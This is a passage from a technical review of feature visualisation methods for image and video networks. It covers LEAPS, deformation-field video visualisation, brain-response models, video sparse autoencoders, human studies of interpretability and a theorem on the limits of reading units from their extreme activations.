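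The coherence term makes the video change gradually without standing still. Let d be the distance between the last layer's activations at two moments. The penalty is d if the moments are consecutive and max(0, 1 − d) if they are further apart. A distance of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the loss for consecutive moments but 0.8 for moments further apart. Stergiou and Deligiannis applied the term only to the last layer because applying it to all layers produced nearly static videos.

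A single stimulus also shows only one version of an action. The diversity term therefore matches the means and variances stored in batch normalisation layers, as DeepInversion does. But it takes them from a second video network, X3D-S, which the paper calls the verifier.

The table shows how often each network classified the generated videos correctly. The networks studied were a three-dimensional ResNet-50 and Video Swin-B, a transformer, both trained on the 400 actions in the Kinetics-400 dataset.

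| Method | ResNet-50 itself | Verifier | Swin-B itself | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | 41.4% | 5.8% | 25.6% | 2.2% |
| Priming only | 67.9% | 53.1% | 71.2% | 58.6% |
| Priming and coherence | 70.4% | 55.8% | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| Priming and diversity | 74.3% | 60.2% | 76.0% | 65.4% |
| Full LEAPS | 86.7% | 68.5% | 87.4% | 74.3% |

For ResNet-50, the share of videos the verifier recognised rose from 5.8% to 68.5%, but this is not an independent test of the full method because the optimisation used the verifier's stored statistics. The results without the diversity term are a fairer test. Priming and coherence alone raised recognition to 55.8%, so most of the improvement did not depend on those statistics.

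The baseline may also be unusually weak. ResNet-50 recognised only 41.4% of the videos made to activate its own class outputs, whereas optimising an image easily raises a classifier's confidence above 99%. Too few steps or overly strong penalties could explain this. If so, better settings would raise the 41.4% figure, but the videos might still look like noise and the verifier might still not recognise them.

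A bigger question, as with VITAL, is how much of the result comes from the real example. Stergiou and Deligiannis point to a stimulus in which most of a trumpet was hidden, yet the generated videos still showed features relevant to the class. Those features may have come from the network under study or from the verifier. Comparing videos made from this stimulus with and without the verifier would help to separate their contributions.

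The priming term worked best when it used every layer. ResNet-50's recognition rate for its own videos was 86.7% with all layers, 69.3% with only the first 80%, and 19.0% with only the first 20%. Matching early textures is evidently not enough to produce a recognisable action.

LEAPS works on convolutional networks and transformers without changes, but the verifier must have batch normalisation. Stergiou and Deligiannis suggest using several stimulus videos when no such verifier is available. The method is also slow, since the forward and backward passes through ResNet-50 together take about two seconds per step, and the 2,000 steps for one video take more than an hour.

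### Splitting a clip into a picture and its movement

LEAPS produces more recognisable videos but leaves the viewer to work out which movements matter. Li and Li (2025), in *Feature Visualization in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead split an optimised clip into one still image I and a deformation field D_t for each frame. The field gives a horizontal and a vertical displacement for every pixel. The colour of pixel p in frame t is

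V_t(p) = I(p + D_t(p)).

Suppose a row of the still image is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the displacement is +1 everywhere. Each pixel then takes its value from the pixel on its right, so the row becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the bright spot moves one place to the left. Displacements that vary across the image can stretch, bend or break it up.

The method has two stages. The first is ordinary activation maximisation on the pixels of a 16-frame clip, with random shifts and changes of scale in both space and time. It runs for 1,500 steps. The second stage takes the finished clip V and minimises

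L = average over t of ‖V_t − W(I, D_t)‖² + average over t of TV(D_t) + TV(I) + ‖V₀ − I‖²,

where W(I, D_t) is the frame rebuilt with the equation above and TV is total variation. The first term makes the rebuilt frames match the clip, and the next two keep the movement and the still image smooth. The last term keeps the still image close to the first frame, V₀. Without it, Li and Li found the still image hard to interpret, and therefore the deformations as well.

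Li and Li first tried to extend Fourier optimisation to three dimensions, but the results contained artefacts. They explain that the strengths of the waves cover a much wider range in video, so one fixed set of weights may not suit every filter. This seems plausible, because weights that fall as temporal frequency rises also favour slow change. A filter that responds to rapid movement would need different weights from one that responds to a nearly still texture.

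Li and Li also tried to find the still image and the deformations in a single stage, by maximising the activation directly, but this often failed to converge on anything meaningful. The two-stage version is more reliable, but its second stage doesn't use the network, so the rebuilt clip could lose whatever activated the unit. They do not report how strongly the rebuilt clip activates the unit.

The split also assumes that every change in the clip comes from something in the still image moving. The clip can't introduce a new colour halfway through, and it has to represent a flash as pixels moving in from elsewhere. Some channels may respond to such changes. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* reports that early channels of C3D, one of the networks Li and Li studied, respond to colour changes as well as moving edges.

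Li and Li applied the method to C3D and two other networks. Many filters seemed to respond most strongly to patches of texture that jitter, with neighbouring patches moving in different directions. In deeper layers, the movement was more complex and varied more from frame to frame. Li and Li compared these patterns with the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of mice.

Their only evidence is pictures that they judged by eye. They argue that there is no correct answer to compare the pictures with, and that ordinary measures of video quality don't suit such repetitive, jittery clips. But they could have measured activations, for example by checking how far they fell when the movement was frozen or replaced with a smooth drift. This would also have tested whether the filters prefer the jitter. The first stage has no penalty on changes over time, and Feichtenhofer and colleagues got fast,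 oscillating motion when they removed theirs, so the jitter may come as much from the missing penalty as from the filters' preferences.

### Models that predict brain responses

Neuroscientists know roughly what several parts of the visual cortex respond to, so researchers can check feature visualisations of a brain model against this knowledge. The network TRIBE v2 uses features from V-JEPA 2 to predict brain activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) searched for images that activate seven brain regions in this model.

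They optimised a still image and repeated it to fill the 64 frames. V-JEPA 2 processes frames in pairs, so with identical frames the program needed to run only one pair, which cut the computation by a factor of 32. The search used the Fourier coefficients of a grey image and maximised

mean(target region) − mean(rest of the cortex) − 0.001‖S‖²,

where S is the image's Fourier spectrum. Without the second term, the search tended to find images that activated many regions together.

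The pictures for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, contained small edges, and the patterns became larger and more organised from there to V4. Pictures for the fusiform face area (FFA) contained eyes, noses and mouths. For the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes, the search produced only straight parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to interpret as places.

The middle temporal area (MT) responds to motion, but the search found strong stimuli for it that contained no movement. All five runs produced sharp streaks that resembled a long-exposure photograph. The best had a predicted activation of 0.49, 0.70 above random noise and the largest increase for any region. Bladon and Bent suggest that V-JEPA 2 has learned to respond to signs of motion in still images, as motion areas in the human brain do with photographs of moving things. Because nothing in the stimuli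 changed over time, the search can't show whether the model also distinguishes real motion from implied motion.

The best FFA picture had a predicted activation of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. The comparison used only one photograph, but the gap suggests that the search found something more extreme than a typical face. Activation was a poor guide to readability, since the clearest face did not have the highest activation. In the published grid of results, Bladon and Bent replaced one FFA picture with the clearest face their program had ever produced, so the FFA column looks better than it would with only the pictures from the five runs.

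Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *NEvo*, added real movement but stopped using gradients. They built their own model of brain responses on V-JEPA 2 and searched for text prompts for image and video generators. Each prompt is a list of choices, such as the subject, lighting and type of motion. Each round starts with 20 prompts, keeps the best 30% as parents, and makes new prompts by combining the parents and randomly changing some choices.

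The search first tries 400 images and keeps the one with the highest predicted response. It then tries 200 two-second animations of that image. A full run takes about 6,000 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. BrainDiVE, a method that uses gradients to guide a diffusion model, produced mostly artefacts on video, and its clips had lower predicted responses than an average natural clip.

To measure the effect of movement, Tang and colleagues compared the model's predicted response to each finished video with its response to the first frame shown as a still. Movement raised the response by 0.61 in MT and 0.14 in FFA, in the model's arbitrary units. It makes sense that the effect was larger in MT. But the search kept the best of 200 animations, so some gain was likely even in a region insensitive to motion, for instance because a face becomes clearer in later frames. Showing the same frames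 in random order would be a better control.

For the main regions, the search also used only the kinds of description relevant to what each region is known to prefer. The faces it produced for FFA are therefore weak evidence that the method can discover this preference. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues allowed every description and moved step by step along a path through the cortex. The videos changed from colourful textures to moving bodies, then to coordinated actions such as dancing, and finally to face-to-face contact.

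They also started every video from the same picture of two plasticine discs to hold the appearance fixed. Videos optimised for MT mostly made the discs slide or oscillate. Videos optimised for a region involved in social perception gave the discs face-like features and made them interact. Using the same first frame separates motion from appearance more cleanly, though the video generator could still change how the discs looked in later frames.

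Neither study tested its stimuli on people, so the results describe the models and not yet the brain. The same approach can start from recordings of single cells. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes training a convolutional network on the responses of mouse retinal cells to a natural film, then searching the network for the stimuli that activate the cells most.

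### Reading features from real clips

Researchers can avoid the difficulties of generating video by looking at real clips that activate a unit. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (2014) traces activations in such clips back to the pixels. The middle layers of its network, C3D, responded to body parts and trajectories, and the deepest convolutional layer responded to patterns such as moving round objects. Feichtenhofer and colleagues used optimisation to find a billiards unit in a different network that responds to something similar.

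Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) applied this approach to SAE features in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on activations from DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, and from VideoMAE, which processes frames together. The clips mostly showed hands manipulating objects. One DINOv2 feature was active on flat surfaces. Another was active on clips of someone pushing an object off a table, especially at the hand.

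Many features flickered on and off between frames. Dokme and Vishwanath measured the correlation between a feature's activation in one frame and its activation in the next. It was 0.435 for DINOv2's original activations and 0.277 for the SAE features, a fall of 36%. The SAE keeps only the 64 most active features at each position, so a feature that drops from 64th to 65th between frames switches off even if the image has hardly changed.

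Adding a training term that rewards similar features in successive frames raised the correlation to 0.299. A version that also divided the features into two groups reached 0.462, but it explained 28% of the variation in the activations, compared with 45% for the standard SAE. Smoothing the standard SAE's features after training barely changed the correlation at best, and it cut the accuracy of a simple action classifier from 19.1% to about 7%.

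Even with steadier features, the real clips that activated a feature most strongly often had no action in common. Dokme and Vishwanath took the top eight clips for each feature and counted how many showed the most common action among them. The average was 1.36 for the standard SAE and 1.74 for the best alternative. The lowest possible count is 1, and eight random clips from 174 equally common actions would average about 1.15. So most features probably represent objects, scenes, parts of actions, or something that spans several of the dataset's labels.

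A common score for how consistent a feature's top clips are was also misleading. Using each network to measure the similarity of its own clips gave scores of about 0.97 for VideoMAE's features and 0.36 for DINOv2's. Using CLIP for both gave about 0.68 for each, so the large difference came mainly from how the networks measure similarity.

Clips can also lead viewers to mistake a feature for a motion detector when the network has no access to motion. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) describes a test for which entries in a network's activations carry information about speed, direction or acceleration. None of DINOv2's entries passed, as expected, since DINOv2 processes frames separately. The DINOv2 feature for pushing objects off tables must therefore respond to something visible in a single frame, such as a hand near an edge.

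In V-JEPA 2, 83.6% of the entries in layer 11 passed the test for at least one kind of motion, compared with 28.7% in the final layer. Derpanis (2026) also reports in *What, Where, and How* that simple classifiers detected camera motion best from activations 60–70% of the way through V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. They did little better than chance on tests of intuitive physics. The middle layers are therefore more promising targets than the last one for visualising motion in these networks.

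## What tests with people and with the networks themselves show

Li and Li judged their pictures of video filters by eye, as most researchers who make feature visualisations do. But a viewer can find a picture clear and still misunderstand the unit. Researchers can check for this by asking people to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. They can also check whether the network processes an optimised picture the way it processes photographs.

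### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network. Each trial showed two ImageNet photographs, one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. Reference images with high and low activations appeared at the sides. These were either optimised pictures or other photographs. Participants had to pick which of the two ImageNet photographs activated the channel more strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

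The optimised pictures followed the method in *Feature Visualization*, with 1/f weights, decorrelated colours, random shifts, rotations and scalings, and a diversity term. The first experiment used 45 channels from all nine blocks of the network (mixed3a to mixed5b) and had ten participants, who all knew convolutional networks. The second used 80 channels from five of the blocks, had 23 participants (13 of them laypeople), and varied the number of reference images.

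| Experiment and references | Correct with photographs | Correct with optimised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First, nine high and nine low | 92% | 82% |
| Second, nine high and nine low | 91% | 72% |
| Second, one high | 73% | 64% |

People who saw no references did little better than chance, so the optimised pictures did help. Photographs helped more, and participants were also more confident with them and answered almost four seconds faster. The ranking is more certain than the size of the benefit from optimised pictures, because accuracy with them fell from 82% to 72% with the same display. Inexperience doesn't explain the fall, because laypeople did about as well as experts.

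Researchers had picked out nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment as easy to interpret. Participants did only slightly better on these, and the difference was not significant. This is mildly reassuring about published pictures, though nine channels are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The photographs may seem to have had an unfair advantage, since the questions were also about photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how a network responds to natural inputs. That is a fair answer for anyone studying responses to photographs, but it leaves open whether optimised pictures are better at revealing responses to unusual inputs, which is one of the main reasons for making them.

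Another weakness of the test is that a participant who mistakes a branch detector for a bird detector will usually still pick the right photograph, because it probably shows both a branch and a bird.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed the task that the MACO study later borrowed. It uses two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each partly covered by a square, instead of two different photographs. A program tried every position for the square, whose sides were 40% as long as the image's, and kept the two that left the activation highest and lowest. Someone who mistook a branch detector for a bird detector would tend to choose the wrong copy, so the task tests whether people know which part of the photograph causes the activation.

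The test used 18 units of InceptionV1, two from each of the nine blocks, and the same recipe for the optimised pictures. There were five groups of 50 crowdworkers, each with different references:

| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised pictures | 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four optimised pictures | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important square | 66–67% |

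Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Optimised pictures did no better than photographs, even though this test should have given them their greatest advantage, since the usual argument for them is that they isolate what causes the activation. Carelessness among the crowdworkers is an unlikely explanation, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

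Simple rules that ignore the references came close to these scores. Choosing the copy whose square covers less of the main object was right in about 63% of cases, and so was choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area. People can therefore score nearly as well without the references by knowing what tends to matter in any photograph.

However, the test may not be sensitive enough to show differences between kinds of reference. Even the blurred photographs, which nearly give away the area that matters, gave no advantage. A square of fixed size often can't cover exactly the relevant part of an image. The two copies also sometimes had similar activations, and participants tended to do better when the activations differed more. Results varied a lot between units, with most near or just above chance and a few much easier.

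The MACO user study, also described in *Sparks of Explainability*, compared generated pictures only with each other and with no pictures. The user studies of VITAL and EnergyDPS also compared generated pictures with each other. Newer methods may well be better than the recipe in *Feature Visualization* but no better than a good set of photographs.

### More networks and harder questions

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the two-photograph test on nine networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million weights, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images with captions. The researchers drew 84 units at random from the layers of each network and collected 30 answers per unit for each kind of reference. 76,000 answers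 from crowdworkers passed the researchers' quality checks.

The usual settings for optimised pictures came from work on GoogLeNet and did not carry over to other networks. Even two units in the same layer sometimes needed different settings. The program therefore ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradient was no longer shrinking. It also searched for the strongest diversity term at which the pictures still activated the unit at least as much as any photograph did. This made the comparison between networks fairer, but the researchers did not tune every part of the method. The 1/f weights leave too much fine detail on some newer networks, so the regulariser may partly explain the poor results there.

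People did better with photographs than with optimised pictures on every network where the researchers tested both. With photographs, they were right about 80% of the time on all nine networks, and neither larger networks nor more training data helped. They scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT) than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones.

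Optimised pictures from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from any other network except GoogLeNet. Engstrom and colleagues had judged such pictures by eye, and this result confirms that they are also more informative. Even for this network, though, photographs helped far more than optimised pictures.

People were also worse at knowing when to trust the optimised pictures. Confident answers were correct more often than less confident ones for almost all the networks when people saw photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw optimised pictures.

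The study has no results for optimised pictures of vision transformers. The standard recipe gave incoherent images. Zimmermann and colleagues did not use the method of Ghiasi and colleagues because it relies on adding strong noise, which they consider close to a random search. This seems too harsh, as the gradient still determines how the image changes. But they also found that the images became unintelligible without the noise, so caution is warranted. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* states that optimised images are especially hard to interpret in vision transformers, which the 2023 study can neither support nor refute.

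All these results come from easy questions, which used one photograph from each end of the unit's activation range. For two networks, ResNet-50 and a version trained with captions, the researchers made the questions slightly harder. They kept the same references but took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile and the weakly activating one from the 1st. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the collection does, but in a collection the size of ImageNet, about 12,800 photographs activate it even more.

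That small change brought accuracy with optimised pictures close to chance. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers found that the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units had a single smooth peak, with no separate group at the end. This suggests that the most extreme photographs don't activate a unit for some separate reason, which would have made the harder questions unfair. People therefore seem to learn about a unit's most extreme responses from the references, but little about its ordinary ones.

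More recent evidence also suggests that newer networks are not easier to understand. Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people where a feature would be active in a new image and, separately, what the feature represents. They analysed 13,400 answers from 377 participants on six vision transformers. DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP were consistently harder to interpret than transformers of the same size trained to classify labelled images. The two tasks ranked the networks similarly, so the result is less likely to depend on the choice of task. They found no correlation between interpretability and performance on other tasks, but with six networks a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant.

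### Replacing the viewers with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the two-photograph test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Their program uses DreamSim, a network trained to imitate people's judgements of how similar two images are, to measure how closely each of the two photographs resembles the references with high and low activations. A fixed classifier turns these similarities into a choice. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score reflects how well the program does over many such questions.

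The score correlates well with the human results from 2023. According to the companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, it also reproduces the ranking of networks from those results. The researchers applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Testing that many units with people would have taken about 2.1 billion answers, at 30 per unit. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, and interpretability also varied with a layer's position and width. The human study had found no link between accuracy and interpretability when people used photographs, but it covered only nine networks.

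The score rates units, not ways of making pictures, so it can't show whether one regulariser is more faithful than another. It also depends on visual similarity, so the CLIP feature that responds to many copies of any object might score poorly because its photographs look so different from each other, even though a person could spot the repetition. The researchers hope that people will be able to optimise whatever they can measure at this scale. But a network trained to raise the score might have units that fit DreamSim's measure of similarity better than they fit human judgement, and only a new study with people would show this.

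### Do pictures and photographs take the same path?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined the network's activations instead of testing human viewers. If a visualisation of the class "airliner" explains how a network recognises photographs of airliners, it should activate much the same units as those photographs do in the layers before the output. The researchers used class outputs of InceptionV1 because they knew in advance which photographs belonged to each class.

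They chose ten classes at random and made ten pictures for each with the *Feature Visualization* recipe. Then they ran the pictures and correctly classified photographs through the network. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation r between the activations of two images, which compares the order of the values and ignores their exact size. They rescaled the result as

s = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different),

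where r_picture compares a picture with photographs of its class, r_same compares photographs of the same class, and r_different compares photographs of different classes. Suppose the three correlations are 0.31, 0.40 and 0.30. Then s is 0.1, so the picture is barely more like photographs of its class than a photograph of something else would be.

In InceptionV1, s was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Low values in the earliest layers would not matter much, since a picture can have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. But s was also low in some layers that respond to textures and parts of objects, where a picture of a dog should have fur and ears in common with photographs of dogs. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

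To check whether any unusual image would fail this test, the researchers used two other collections of photographs. One was a newer version of ImageNet that is harder for classifiers, and the other contained only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more alike than optimised pictures and photographs were. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that optimised pictures could still be far stranger inputs than either collection. Even then, the network would be processing them differently from photographs.

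The measure may exaggerate the difference. It compares activations position by position, with up to 802,816 values in a layer, so a picture full of dogs' heads will not line up with a photograph of one dog. The rescaling corrects for the imperfect match between any two photographs of dogs, but probably not for all the repetition. The rescaled value is also unstable where r_same and r_different are close, and the researchers left out a few layers where the two differed by less than 0.01.

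Results for the class outputs of one old network, with one recipe, also may not apply to later methods. VITAL would probably do better, because it makes a picture's activations resemble those of photographs. But we would learn less from a good result for VITAL than from one for a method that didn't aim for that resemblance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new method run this check, but stress that passing it doesn't make a method trustworthy. Photographs pass automatically, and they still leave people unsure about the bird and the branch.

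The same paper shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead, with little or no effect on how it handles photographs.

### What a maximum says about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much anyone can learn from a function's extremes. It rests on these assumptions:

- An image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1.
- The unit is a function f that gives each image an activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
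- The visualisation is perfect. It gives the images with the highest and lowest activations, and the two activations, f_max and f_min.
- The viewer applies some fixed rule, however clever, that turns this information into a predicted activation for every image.

A viewer who ignores the pictures and always guesses halfway between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For every rule and every f, there is another function f′ with the same two extreme images and the same two activations, for which the rule is wrong by at least (f_max − f_min)/2 on some image. This holds even if the viewer knows that f is a neural network, fits its training data perfectly, is piecewise linear, or never decreases.

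The proof uses two simple functions. Here is a version with a single pixel x, a minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and a maximum of 1 at x = 0.8:

| x | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first unit stays at 0 until the middle and then climbs, while the second climbs straight away and reaches 1 by the middle. A viewer who sees only the extremes can't distinguish the two units, so any prediction for x = 0.5 will be wrong by at least ½ for one of them. The viewer also can't tell whether the activation there is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

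The units in this example are flat in places, so each has several equally good extreme images. Two linear units with two pixels show that the problem doesn't depend on such ties:

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 | 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first unit depends mainly on whether pixel 1 is bright, and the second on whether pixel 2 is dark. Yet both units have the same best image and the same worst image, because under the limit on pixel values these images depend only on the signs of the weights, not their sizes. With an L2 penalty instead of the limit, the best images would be proportional to (0.9, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.9), and a viewer could tell the units apart. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation could help in this way with linear units. So a regulariser can sometimes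 make a picture more informative as well as easier to look at.

The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that a misleading partner f′ exists, not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues agree, and leave open how often this happens. They point out that their examples are very simple functions, so one can't dismiss them as too contrived for a network to learn.

The theorem also measures a rule by its largest error on any image. Since photographs are a tiny fraction of all images, a rule could work well on nearly every photograph and still fail badly on some pattern of static. The researchers say similar results hold for average errors, but with constants that depend on the number of pixels, and these constants could make the guarantee very weak for full-size images.

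Borowski and colleagues' participants were right 82% of the time with optimised pictures, which is consistent with the theorem because people's guesses can happen to suit the units that training produces. The questions they were asked were also much easier than predicting a unit's activation for any image. The collapse in accuracy at the 99th percentile is closer to what one would expect from the theorem.

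Showing several photographs instead of one optimised image doesn't escape the theorem, since two functions can share their top ten images and differ elsewhere. In principle, a whole distribution of images can do better. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, the target distribution q_β is a reweighted version of the distribution of natural images p, and rearranging its formula gives the activation as

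s(x) = [log(q_β(x)/p(x)) + log Z]/β,

so anyone who knew both distributions exactly could work out the activation of every natural image, up to an unknown constant. A viewer who sees four samples knows nothing like that much.

The theorem also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1. They started gradient ascent from the photographs that activated each unit most and measured the angle by which the gradient turned between steps. People in the 2023 study had tended to understand units better when the path was straighter over the first steps, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and people's accuracy. But the correlation weakened over longer stretches, and a different measure of straightness over the whole path showed almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

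They conclude that feature visualisation is suitable for forming hypotheses about a unit but not for confirming them. Olah and colleagues had recommended using it with other tools, so the disagreement is smaller than the paper's title suggests.

### Why realistic pictures can be unfaithful

Studies with people are slow, so papers on new methods usually compare pictures with automatic scores. FID is one of the most common. A standard network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists for real images with the mean m and covariance S for generated ones:

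FID = ‖μ − m‖² + Tr(Σ + S − 2(ΣS)^½),

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real images have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated ones have 5 and 2, the FID is 2² + 1² = 5.

The formula doesn't contain a(x), the activation of the unit that the pictures are supposed to explain. A set of pictures gets the same FID whichever network they came from. The other common scores can also be high for a picture that explains nothing:

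| Score | What it measures | An unhelpful picture that does well |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the unit | how strongly the unit responds | static from plain gradient ascent |
| Recognition by the same network | whether the network assigns the intended class | the same static |
| Recognition by other classifiers | whether the picture works on several networks | any typical photograph of the class |
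| Recognition by CLIP | whether the picture matches the class name | any typical photograph of the class |
| FID | whether the features resemble those of real images | a random set of photographs |
| Image quality | whether the picture looks natural | any good photograph |

The scores detect different faults. Görgün and colleagues report how well both the network and CLIP recognise the images, and together these two scores exclude most static. But a program that returned photographs of the class without using the network would score well on every row except perhaps the first.

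A faithful picture can also score badly. If a classifier recognises sheep mostly by the grass around them, an accurate picture for its "sheep" output would be a green field, which CLIP would probably not match with the word "sheep". Nguyen and colleagues' network trained on photographs with swapped colour channels is a real example, because its pictures would score worse for realism on account of their colours. Scores for realism are therefore least reliable when a network has learned something strange, which is often what researchers most want to find out.

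A further problem with using a network as the judge is that what helps a network may not help a person. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) compared methods that select the most important pixels of a face, and asked people and a classifier to name the emotion from those pixels alone. With 6% of the pixels, people did worse than the classifier. With more than 45%, people made no mistakes, while the classifier was right only about 60% of the time. The choice of method made a clear difference to people's results and much less of a difference to the classifier's. These methods explain single decisions and don't generate pictures, but the same problem could arise with methods that do.

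Changing real photographs tests faithfulness more directly. If a picture suggests that a unit detects fur, researchers can add fur to some photographs, remove it from others and measure how the activation changes. OpenAI's test with noodles and frying pans was similar. Repeating the test for pictures made with different regularisers would show which regulariser led viewers to the right feature, even if its pictures were not the most lifelike.
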